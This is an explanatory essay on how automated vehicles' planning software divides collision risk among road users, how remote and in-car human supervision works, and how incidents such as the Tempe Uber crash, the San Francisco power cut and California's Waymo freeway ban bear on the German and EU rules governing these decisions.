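# Fair decisions by automated vehicles that drive without close human supervision

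## How an automated vehicle chooses its movements, and why the choice is an ethical one

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for at least part of a trip. Some are private cars that drive themselves on a motorway and hand control back at the exit. Others are taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, which Waymo, a company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, first offered in 2020. In both, software called the planner uses sensor data and predictions to choose the vehicle's next movements. It sets the speed, the gap to the car in front and the position in the lane, and revises them several times a second, usually without human approval. Each setting slightly raises the risk of a collision for some people and slightly lowers it for others, and makes some people wait so that others don't have to.

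Engineers and regulators classify these vehicles on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5, defined by the standards organisation SAE International. At level 1, software helps with either steering or speed. At level 2, it handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system asks. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for such a system in 2021, at first for slow motorway traffic. Level 4 needs no driver within set limits, such as one district of a city, and level 5 would need none anywhere. According to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, the scale measures how much the driver still does and indicates little about technical sophistication.

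A semi-automated vehicle relies on a person for some tasks, but that person does not approve each manoeuvre. Examples include level 3 cars and level 4 taxis whose operators employ remote staff to advise vehicles that get stuck. Level 2 cars are a borderline case because a driver who watches constantly is supervising closely, but many drivers do not watch constantly.

### One planning cycle

Suppose an automated car is doing 70 km/h on a two-lane country road. A cyclist is riding ahead of it at 20 km/h, and a lorry is approaching in the other lane.

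The cycle starts with detection. Cameras, radar and laser scanners return raw measurements, and software turns them into a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and degree of confidence that never reaches 100%. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, the transport researcher Goodall (2016) imagines a vehicle that must decide whether to change lanes. It calculates a 90% probability that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% probability that she will run into the road, and a 98% probability that its blind spot is clear.

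The next step is prediction, which already produced the 70% in that example. For each object, the software estimates a spread of possible positions at every moment over the next few seconds. The cyclist may swerve round a drain cover, for instance, or the lorry may drift towards the centreline. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner that treats each forecast as a bell curve around the most likely position. In the paper's worked examples, the planner predicts two seconds ahead.

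The planner then generates candidate trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each point. Here the candidates might include slowing to 20 km/h behind the cyclist, overtaking at once with a metre to spare, or overtaking at once with more room by putting two wheels over the centreline. Some planners generate many candidates and compare them. The planner built by Tolksdorf and colleagues instead searches for the best trajectory by solving an optimisation problem.

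Either way the planner needs a score, and a cost function supplies it. In its simplest form:

cost = (w₁ × risk) + (w₂ × delay) + (w₃ × discomfort)

The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest cost. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each aim counts relative to the others. Doubling w₂ could make the car overtake where it would have waited, even in the same place with the same sensor readings. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that the choice of this balance is currently left mainly to the vehicle's designer.

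Finally, the vehicle executes the start of the chosen trajectory, then takes new measurements and plans again, so it never carries out most of each plan. The gap the cyclist gets is therefore the result of dozens of small recalculations, and neither a person nor the machine decides on it at any single moment. If a person did decide it, they did so earlier, when they wrote the cost function.

### Risk, and how a sideways move transfers it

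The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person, with harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the chance of hitting a cyclist is 1 in 10,000 and the likely harm is 0.5, the cyclist's risk is 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005. The international standards body ISO defines risk more loosely, as a combination of probability and severity, according to *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*. Multiplication is the usual way to combine the two, but a person need not accept the ranking it produces. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) point out that someone who prefers one certain death to two certain deaths need not prefer a one-in-two chance of one death to a one-in-three chance of two, even though multiplication ranks the one-in-two chance as the smaller risk.

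A 2015 Google patent, which Goodall discusses, illustrates how a vehicle might use such numbers. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Edging into the left lane would give a better view but add some danger. The patent assigns hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which multiply to a penalty of 1. The penalty for being struck from behind is 10,000 × 0.03% = 3. The penalties for all four kinds of crash on the list add up to 6.5, while the penalty for interfering with a planned right turn is 50, more than seven times as much. Goodall cautions that the figures are only examples, but someone has to choose the figures for any working system of this type.

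In the country road example, the car can pass close to the cyclist or half a metre further out, nearer the lorry. The numbers here are invented. If the car passes close, it hits the cyclist in 4 of every 100,000 passes and the lorry in 1. If it passes further out, it hits the cyclist in 1 of every 100,000 passes and the lorry in 3. Hitting the cyclist causes the cyclist a harm of 0.5. Hitting the lorry causes a harm of 0.8 to the car's passenger and 0.1 to the lorry driver.

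| Person | Risk per 100,000 passes, close line | Risk per 100,000 passes, wide line |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Car passenger | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Lorry driver | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Moving half a metre sideways lowers the risk to the cyclist but raises it for the passenger and the lorry driver. Passing close to the cyclist creates less total risk, but the cyclist bears more than two thirds of it. The arithmetic alone doesn't settle which is better. Braking and waiting would reduce both risks but delay the passenger and anyone behind.

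Human drivers make the same trade. In *How do oncoming traffic and cyclist lane position influence cyclist overtaking by drivers?*, Rasch, Boda and colleagues (2020) had 18 people overtake a robot cyclist on a Swedish airfield while an inflatable car came the other way. Drivers held back in 23 of 33 runs when the oncoming car was about to arrive, but went ahead in 31 of 35 when they had more time. Those who went ahead left about 0.36 metres less room when the cyclist rode further out in the lane. The researchers attribute this to drivers giving up some of the cyclist's margin to avoid a head-on crash.

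How an automated vehicle moves depends heavily on whose risk its software's cost function counts. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated traffic scenarios with a planner that minimised only the risk to its own car, then with one that averaged that risk with the risk to everyone else. The averaging planner raised the car's own risk score by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the score of every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. At a T-junction, the first planner turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the averaging planner stopped to let it pass. Unlike real road users, the simulated ones did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well they could predict its movements, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real streets.

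### Goodall's argument

Goodall (2014) argues in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that driving at any useful speed carries some risk, even with perfect sensors and hardware that never fails. A car at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop, and a loaded articulated lorry needs eight. To eliminate risk, the software would have to foresee everything that nearby road users might do in that time, which is impossible at the distances vehicles keep. The vehicle, or its programmer beforehand, must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. These decisions arise continually, and too quickly for a driver to oversee. Goodall considers them ethical decisions because any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics.

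Dividing risk between the cyclist and the passenger is an ethical choice, although a sceptical engineer could accept the rest of the argument and still call the division technical. Engineers can estimate the risks in the table above, but those estimates don't determine which person should bear the larger risk.

Goodall answers nine criticisms in the chapter, three of which bear directly on vehicles without close supervision. One is that automated vehicles will eventually stop crashing, leaving no risk to allocate. Goodall replies that even if every vehicle were flawless, vehicles would still meet animals, pedestrians and cyclists, which together were involved in about 380,000 crashes in the United States in 2000. Vehicles also could not take evasive action every time a collision seemed possible. A driver who approaches a stationary queue at speed and moves into the turning lane at the last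 moment looks, until then, exactly like a driver about to hit the queue, and a car that took evasive action each time this happened would itself be dangerous.

Another criticism is that the human makes the ethical decisions at levels 2 and 3 because a human is always available. Goodall cites a test-track study in which a quarter of drivers read something while the car steered itself, even with a researcher sitting beside them. An American road design manual allows drivers 7 to 14 seconds to take in an unusual situation and respond to it at 100 km/h, though this figure does not measure how fast people retake control of an automated car. Car radar of the time could detect objects about 9 seconds ahead. Even with that caveat, these figures suggest that in an emergency the software will often have acted before the driver understands what is going on.

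A third criticism, which Goodall regards as perhaps the strongest, is that if automation saves lives overall, ethics work that delays it leads to more deaths. Part of the answer was that the safety gain was still speculative in 2014, which may have changed since. The other part, which does not depend on the date, is that total deaths could fall while deaths among cyclists rise, and the public might well reject that outcome. The distribution of risk therefore matters as well as the total, but this does not show that deployment should wait until the distribution is settled.

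### What changes when a firm programs the choice

Human drivers also shift risk onto others, yet most people regard ordinary driving as plainly permissible. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016), most philosophers would drop a theory of risk if shown that it forbids driving. The case for giving software more scrutiny than human drivers rests on four features of the programmed choice, some of which support it better than others.

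One difference is timing. A driver who meets a jaywalker has perhaps a second and acts on instinct. In an automated vehicle, as Goodall puts it, logic in software replaces instinct, and a programmer may have written that logic years before the crash. Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, adds that people can therefore set principles for sharing risk in advance, instead of only judging a driver afterwards. The contrast is not absolute, because drivers also decide things in advance, when they buy a heavy car or make a habit of speeding, and a programmer writes a rule without ever seeing the particular cyclist. Still, designers have time to deliberate, so they cannot use haste as an excuse in the way drivers often can.

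Scale matters more, because a habit that would probably never lead a single driver to hit anyone does cause collisions when it is repeated a million times. Over a million passes, the close line in the example produces 40 collisions with cyclists and 10 with lorries, while the wide line produces 10 and 30. Krügel and Uhl note more generally that some collisions become unavoidable once a situation has occurred a million times. Goodall applies this point to another Google patent, in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, this leaves truck drivers slightly safer than the drivers of small cars, though none of these drivers agreed to it.

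A million human drivers would do the same damage if they all shared one habit, but their habits vary. A cyclist in ordinary traffic meets both generous and mean drivers, and the differences partly even out. A fleet running one planner applies the same rule every time, so an error in the rule always affects the same kind of person. The firm can also correct the error everywhere with one software release. Nobody has that power over human drivers, and it makes the firm answerable for the whole pattern.

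The firm also has a commercial interest in how the vehicle moves. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) gives reasons to doubt that companies will respect an ethical limit that cuts their profits, since they generally base their decisions on what customers want. Because the customer rides inside the vehicle, a company may favour passengers over cyclists. Human drivers act from self-interest too, though, and a courier paid by the delivery also has a commercial reason to squeeze past a cyclist. Customers may also be less selfish than this concern implies. Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to position an automated car between two other road users on a screen. On average they moved it away from the vehicle with more people in it, and they did much the same when they imagined themselves on board, although the middle position was the safest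 for them. Participants gave up nothing by moving a slider, so this is weak evidence about what people would buy, but it suggests that firms have more room to protect people outside the vehicle than they may suppose.

The remaining question is consent, since the cyclist never agreed to share the road with the firm's planner or with human drivers. *How does the method change what we measure?* expresses the common view that anyone who takes part in traffic consents to a certain level of risk. This argument is weak for a child who has no other way to walk to school. Another approach appeals to people's interests instead, using the reasoning in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that a change that improves a person's chances is in that person's interest even if it turns out badly, just as taking the safer form of transport is prudent even when it crashes. This would justify automated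 vehicles to everyone whose risk they lower, but not to people whose risk they raise.

The remaining difference between human and automated driving is in who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose questions about risk Goodall takes up, separates these three roles. A human driver has all three, deciding how to pass, saving the time and sitting in the car that may hit the lorry. With a driverless taxi, the firm decides, the firm and the passenger benefit, and the cyclist only bears the risk. The people who wrote the cost function are not on the road. Kauppinen, writing about unavoidable accidents, argues that merely choosing to use a self-driving vehicle usually makes a person liable to some degree for the danger it creates. If that also holds for ordinary overtaking, it is a reason to prefer the wide line in the example despite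 its higher total.

### Crash dilemmas and ordinary driving

Public debate has mostly focused on much rarer cases. In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a version for cars, a child runs out in front of a tunnel, and the software must either hit the child or steer the passenger into the wall. The Moral Machine survey put dilemmas of this type to millions of people online. Krügel and Uhl observe that these dilemmas are ordinary driving with a collision made certain, so only its severity is left to discuss. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, notes that they also set aside questions of legal and moral responsibility, which real crashes raise immediately. They are still useful, and Goodall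 treats them as a stress test. For example, a planner that always minimises total harm, if forced to hit one of two motorcyclists, would choose the one wearing a helmet, which many people would find unfair. Nyholm also reports that the philosopher Geoff Keeling defends the dilemmas as idealisations, comparable to the ideal gas law in physics. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) summarises a document review which found that manufacturers' own reports do not mention the trolley problem and refer to "edge cases" instead. Himmelreich, a philosopher writing for general readers, goes further and calls extreme situations a distraction. That is too strong if they can expose a bad rule before cars use it on the road. But a planner may run for years without meeting a true dilemma, and on almost every trip it has to decide how much room to leave people.

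## Working out who supervises which decisions

A vehicle's planning software sets speeds and gaps on its own, so a firm that says people oversee its vehicles cannot mean that they approve each movement. Supervision ranges from a driver who must watch the road to office staff who respond to requests for help from a driverless taxi. These arrangements differ in what the person sees, what they can change and how long a change takes to affect the vehicle's motion.

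### People inside the car

A level 2 driver can see the road and override the software at any moment with the pedals or the wheel. This is in principle the strongest oversight any automated vehicle has, but it is limited because the driver cannot see what the software plans to do. If the car is closing on a cyclist, it may be about to brake or move out, or it may not have detected the cyclist, and at first the driver cannot tell which. The driver can take over early, usually unnecessarily, or wait until something is clearly wrong, while the car travels 14 metres every second at 50 km/h.

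Drivers also correct only what looks like a mistake. If a planner leaves every cyclist 20 centimetres less room than it should, hardly any driver will notice, but over a million passes the difference will injure people. So even an attentive level 2 driver can catch blunders but is a poor check on how the software distributes risk.

A driver using a level 3 system may not be watching the road when the car requests a takeover. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers such systems on motorways, gives the driver at least ten seconds after the request before the car begins to stop by itself. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in that time, and the software has to handle any emergency on the way. The driver can change how the car drives after taking over, but until then the software controls the gap to a motorcyclist in the next lane.

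Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" sits within reach of the controls and need not watch the road, but must take over when the car issues a "transition demand". The user-in-charge is not responsible for how the car drives while the system is engaged. That seems right, since someone who is allowed to look away cannot supervise the car's individual driving decisions.

### People at a distance

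A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so it depends on remote assistance from staff who advise it when it requests help. In Waymo's system, described in *Advice, not control* (2026), the car sends a request, an assistant replies, and the software decides whether to use the reply. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* describes 70 assistants who "monitor" 3,000 vehicles, but Waymo says they do not continuously monitor any.

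Assistants see the car's sensor data and interpret the scene for it. According to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, questions to Waymo's staff range from whether the cabin is clean to whether the car may pass an emergency vehicle. A typical exchange takes a few seconds, and the car usually solves the problem before the assistant answers.

Waymo's remote assistants do not steer its cars. Some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) to clear a traffic lane, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The company told the US Senate that this had never happened outside training. Tesla lets its operators, who work in Austin and Palo Alto, drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) once everything else has failed. In a letter that Futurism quotes, the company calls this its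 "final escalation maneuver". At that speed, the remote operator controls how much space the car leaves and when it brakes, subject to network delay.

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a human being who can switch it off remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a van blocks the lane beside a solid line, it stops in the safest place it can. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. The car then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the data the supervisor needs to judge it. Because the car is standing still, the supervisor has time to decide whether to approve the manoeuvre. Even with approval, the car must not carry it out if it would endanger someone.

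Britain instead places the duty on a company. When a car drives with no user-in-charge, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator must detect and respond to problems during the trip. The Act leaves the details to regulations, so what the operator's staff see and how quickly they must act will depend on them and on how each firm sets up its control room. It is easier to hold the German supervisor to account for a particular approval than the British operator, but easier to hold the operator to account for having too few staff, which was the more pressing problem in San Francisco.

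### What the firms disclosed in 2026

Most of the public data on remote staff comes from one inquiry. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and in March his office published its findings as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven firms declined to say how often their vehicles need help. Tesla told Markey that the answer would reveal trade secrets. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Futurism, suspects that firms stay quiet because the figure would show how limited their systems are.

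Older evidence does little to settle the matter. The letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that opened the inquiry cited a former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two counts may not measure the same thing, and both describe a much smaller service than today's. A current count would also need careful interpretation, because a car that drives cautiously might send more requests for help than one that drives recklessly.

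In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This ratio is only a rough guide to how much attention each car can get, because it includes cars parked at depots and staff who deal with collisions and the police. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines.

Dividing staff time by the number of rides shows roughly how much human attention each ride can get. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week. With seventy people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week, or about one hour for every 340 miles and less than two minutes per ride. That is too little for a human to approve each manoeuvre. But it is enough for about ten exchanges of ten seconds each, so the staffing figures don't show whether a typical ride needs help several times or never.

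The fleet has grown since then. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that two recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. If Waymo still had only 70 assistants on duty, each would now serve 64 cars.

Markey also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. The figures below are one-way, and the distances are how far a car moves in that time at 50 km/h.

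| Firm | Reported one-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst | 1.4–1.9 m, 6.9 m at worst |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | 4.2 m, then 1.1 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 4.6 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay. The omission matters more for Tesla because its staff may drive the car remotely, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. No study or federal standard sets an equivalent limit for giving remote advice.

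### Which decisions a remote person can reach

If a Waymo car doing 50 km/h sends a question to an assistant abroad, it travels 3.5 metres before the question arrives. A reply that takes as long to come back brings the distance to 7 metres, not counting any time for the assistant to think. One second to look and answer, which is quick for an unfamiliar street, brings the total to 21 metres, whereas a car braking hard from that speed on a dry road stops in about 14 metres.

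A remote person cannot decide whether the car brakes for a child, swerves round a fallen ladder or gives a cyclist another half metre of room, because the planner would have revised its decision many times before the question arrived. A faster network would not help much, since most of the delay is the time a person needs to understand the scene.

A remote person can supervise decisions that can wait. A car facing a closed street can stand still while someone works out whether it should turn round, take another route or follow a builder who is waving it through. Some situations involve both decisions that can wait and decisions that can't. For example, an assistant may approve going round a parked van, but the planner still chooses how closely to pass the person unloading it as the car drives by.

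Decisions supervised by remote assistants can still affect who is in danger. US crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to Senator Markey's office. All seven firms had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But a car requests help when its software cannot interpret a scene, so the software is poorly equipped to recognise a wrong answer. It may reject a suggestion to drive into a wall that its sensors can detect, but it has less information to check an answer about whether a bus is loading children.

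Remote staff handle exceptions, some of them serious, but have no part in the continuous choice of speeds and gaps. A firm therefore cannot cite its remote staff as evidence that a human approved how its cars divide risk between passengers and cyclists.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put the traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before crossing. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and slowed the replies. At a city hearing in March 2026 the company confirmed that its remote staff had been overwhelmed, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs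 testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

During the December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped in the road while they waited for answers. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) adds that each lasted at least two minutes. A Waymo spokesperson put the number of cars that entered the area at just over 800, so some stopped more than once, although some accounts treat 1,593 as the number of cars that stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on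 hold.

A shortage of assistants may not be the whole explanation. The 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 p.m. average about two an hour for each of the 70 assistants. The real load was probably heavier, because the assistants were also serving Waymo's other cities, the stoppages were probably bunched in the evening, and many other requests would have delayed a car by less than two minutes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the firm may have queued and assigned requests badly, so that each delay caused more, or that the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Some taxis were also blocking others, and a system that treats each car separately cannot easily determine which one to free first. CBS News reports that cars also lost their mobile connection when the network failed, a problem that more assistants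 could not have solved.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He is right about the suspension, but his distinction is too sharp. Somebody designed the software to stop and ask when unsure, and that rule distributes risk. It protects the passenger and anyone crossing the junction, but delays the people behind, including a patient in an ambulance. One car following the rule does little harm to others, but when hundreds follow it on the same evening, the harm can outweigh the benefit.

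Smith also questions whether such a car belongs at level 4. He argues that level 3 may be the better label if the car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, because it still depends on a person to get it out of trouble. Designers need a fallback for when nobody answers a car's request for help, and stopping wherever the car happens to be is often a bad one. Seven months later, during the Fourth of July fireworks, robotaxis stalled in San Francisco's traffic lanes again. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them.

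### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of control under which people could control a vehicle's choice of gap even when no one has time to approve it. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it, neither of which requires anyone to be watching.

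A vehicle meets their tracking condition if its behavior responds to the relevant reasons people have, and would change if those reasons changed. A car that gives a wobbling child on a bicycle more room than a steady adult is tracking a reason that nearly everyone accepts. If it gives both the same room because its software treats all cyclists alike, it isn't tracking that reason, even if it never hits anybody. Some researchers have begun to score trajectories against reasons of this sort. The hard part is deciding whose reasons count, since the passenger wants to arrive, the cyclist wants space, and the driver behind wants to pass them both.

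The tracing condition requires that the vehicle's actions can be traced back to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understood what the system could do and recognised their own responsibility for its effects. Formally naming someone as responsible does not meet the condition if that person did not know how the software behaved. Nor does an engineer meet it if they understood the software but had no reason to think they were responsible for the outcome.

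On this view, meaningful human control of a car does not require anyone in the driver's seat, and even a trained employee at the wheel does not guarantee it.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car had a driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to take over if the software failed, although Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists the case among collisions caused by driverless cars.

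The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds. The car was doing about 70 km/h when its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, more than 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never identified that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause at this point because false alarms had been making the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the pause, the car neither braked nor warned Vasquez. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

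Vasquez had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television programme. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, and named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software drove, and had rarely used its recordings to check what its drivers were doing.

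The car failed the tracking condition well before the last second, because it did not respond to the most important reason on the road, that a person was walking into its path. The one-second pause did respond to a human reason, the wish to avoid needless braking, but it put that wish ahead of Herzberg's life in the rare case where the alarm was real. The engineers presumably accepted this because they relied on the driver to intervene.

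Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez had the formal duty and neglected it, so she bears some responsibility. But nothing she could see from her seat distinguished a car about to brake from one that had begun a silent pause, and the people who knew about the pause were not in the car. The courts traced the death to her alone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term only partly fits Vasquez, because watching the road was her whole job and she was not doing it, but it fits Uber's arrangement well, since the firm relied on hours of unbroken attention from one person with almost nothing to do.

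### Whether supervising the design is enough

People can supervise the rule a car uses to make decisions about gaps, braking and swerves, instead of supervising each decision. Engineers decide in advance how the car should weigh a cyclist's safety against a passenger's, then test the result and correct it. They have time to consult other people, and one correction reaches every car.

After the power cut, Waymo changed how people supervise its cars at dark signals. Previously, a remote assistant might have to confirm a single crossing. Now the company can tell the whole fleet that a region has lost power, and the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as its product manager Chinmay Jain told the hearing, according to Wang. People still decide how cars should treat a dark junction, but they make that decision once for the whole fleet. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor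 whom CBS News interviewed about the hearing, goes further and argues that less human interference would make the cars safer. He thinks the cars could have pulled over without a mobile signal, and he blames regulators for insisting on a connection.

However, a mistaken instruction to the fleet causes errors at every crossing until somebody notices, while an assistant who misjudges a junction affects only one crossing. Engineers can also write rules only for situations they have thought of, and nobody at Uber had provided for a woman walking a bicycle across a road at night. Responsibility can also become unclear when forty people have each adjusted part of a cost function and none of them chose the resulting gap.

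Because nobody can physically approve each of these decisions, supervision has to apply to the rule behind them. Somebody must own that rule and be able to explain why it treats cyclists as it does. That person needs to learn how the rule affects people on real roads, including those who never file a complaint, and needs the authority to withdraw it quickly. The case for keeping remote staff is stronger where they can be reached in time, as with a blocked road, because written rules do worst in unforeseen situations. A firm that relies on remote staff needs to plan for all its cars needing help at once.

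### California's freeway ban

Supervision of the design can fall short even when a firm, its engineers and a regulator are all paying attention, as it did in California in 2026. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled its whole fleet, then 3,871 vehicles. Its recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), said the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone or might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second possible cause is an error of weighting. A car may see the cones and still enter the closed lane because its software ranks some other danger higher, which puts road workers at risk.

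Waymo changed the software and began returning to freeways in late July. Rivers reports that its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 9 November. About a day later, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while officers cleared debris, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles. According to Freedom Bunker, the patrol had no communication with the company about the incident.

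On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. A department spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" where construction crews were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities.

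CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports statements from the department and Waymo, neither of which said whether any of the cars had requested help. Remote assistance would have been a weak safeguard anyway, because it starts with a request from the car, and nothing triggers a request when the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one. Even if the car sent a request, at 100 km/h it would travel 14 metres during the signal's round trip to an operator abroad, not counting the time the operator needed to look at the picture. The German technical supervisor would face the same difficulty, since the supervisor also relies largely on the car to report that something is wrong.

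The officers on Interstate 280 were the only people who could correct an individual choice as it happened, which they did by parking in the cars' way. Everyone else with power over these cars acted on their design. Waymo's engineers changed the software, but the change failed, and the regulator then withdrew permission for a whole class of road. That ended the incursions, but by then road workers had carried the extra risk for almost six weeks without having been asked.

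The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Meanwhile, *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. They have the job that Vasquez had. Whether they do it better will depend on how long Waymo expects each specialist to watch a car that rarely needs help, and on whether the car warns them in time.

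## What the law already settles and what it leaves to the designer

Few laws specify how engineers should rank one hazard against another. California's ban, for example, kept Waymo's cars off freeways but did not address this. Some rules forbid certain reasons for a decision, and the clearest of these are in Germany and the European Union. Others require a result for road users, as the rule Britain is drafting would. Others require the manufacturer to follow a procedure, as most of a new United Nations regulation does.

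### Reasons a planner may not use

In June 2017 a German government commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published twenty ethical rules for automated driving. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. The ban on offsetting has roots in constitutional law. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have used the passengers' deaths as a means of saving others.

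The code is not legally binding, but the 2021 act on autonomous driving turned part of it into law, in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. A driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, so it should hit a parked van rather than a person. If every option endangers someone's life, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The statute does not list those characteristics, and it leaves out the code's ban on offsetting victims against one another.

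The EU repeated the clause almost word for word a year later in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets technical requirements for fully automated vehicles. Where a choice between risks to human life is unavoidable, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The next clause, which has no counterpart in the German statute, forbids the vehicle to put the lives of people inside above the lives of those outside. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 to add rules for automated parking but left both clauses unchanged.

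Under the clause about people outside the vehicle, a manufacturer may not value a passenger above a cyclist, but it may value them equally or put the cyclist first. Valuing them equally doesn't guarantee that they share the risk equally. In the country road example, a planner that counts everyone's risk equally and ignores delay passes close to the cyclist, who then bears most of the risk.

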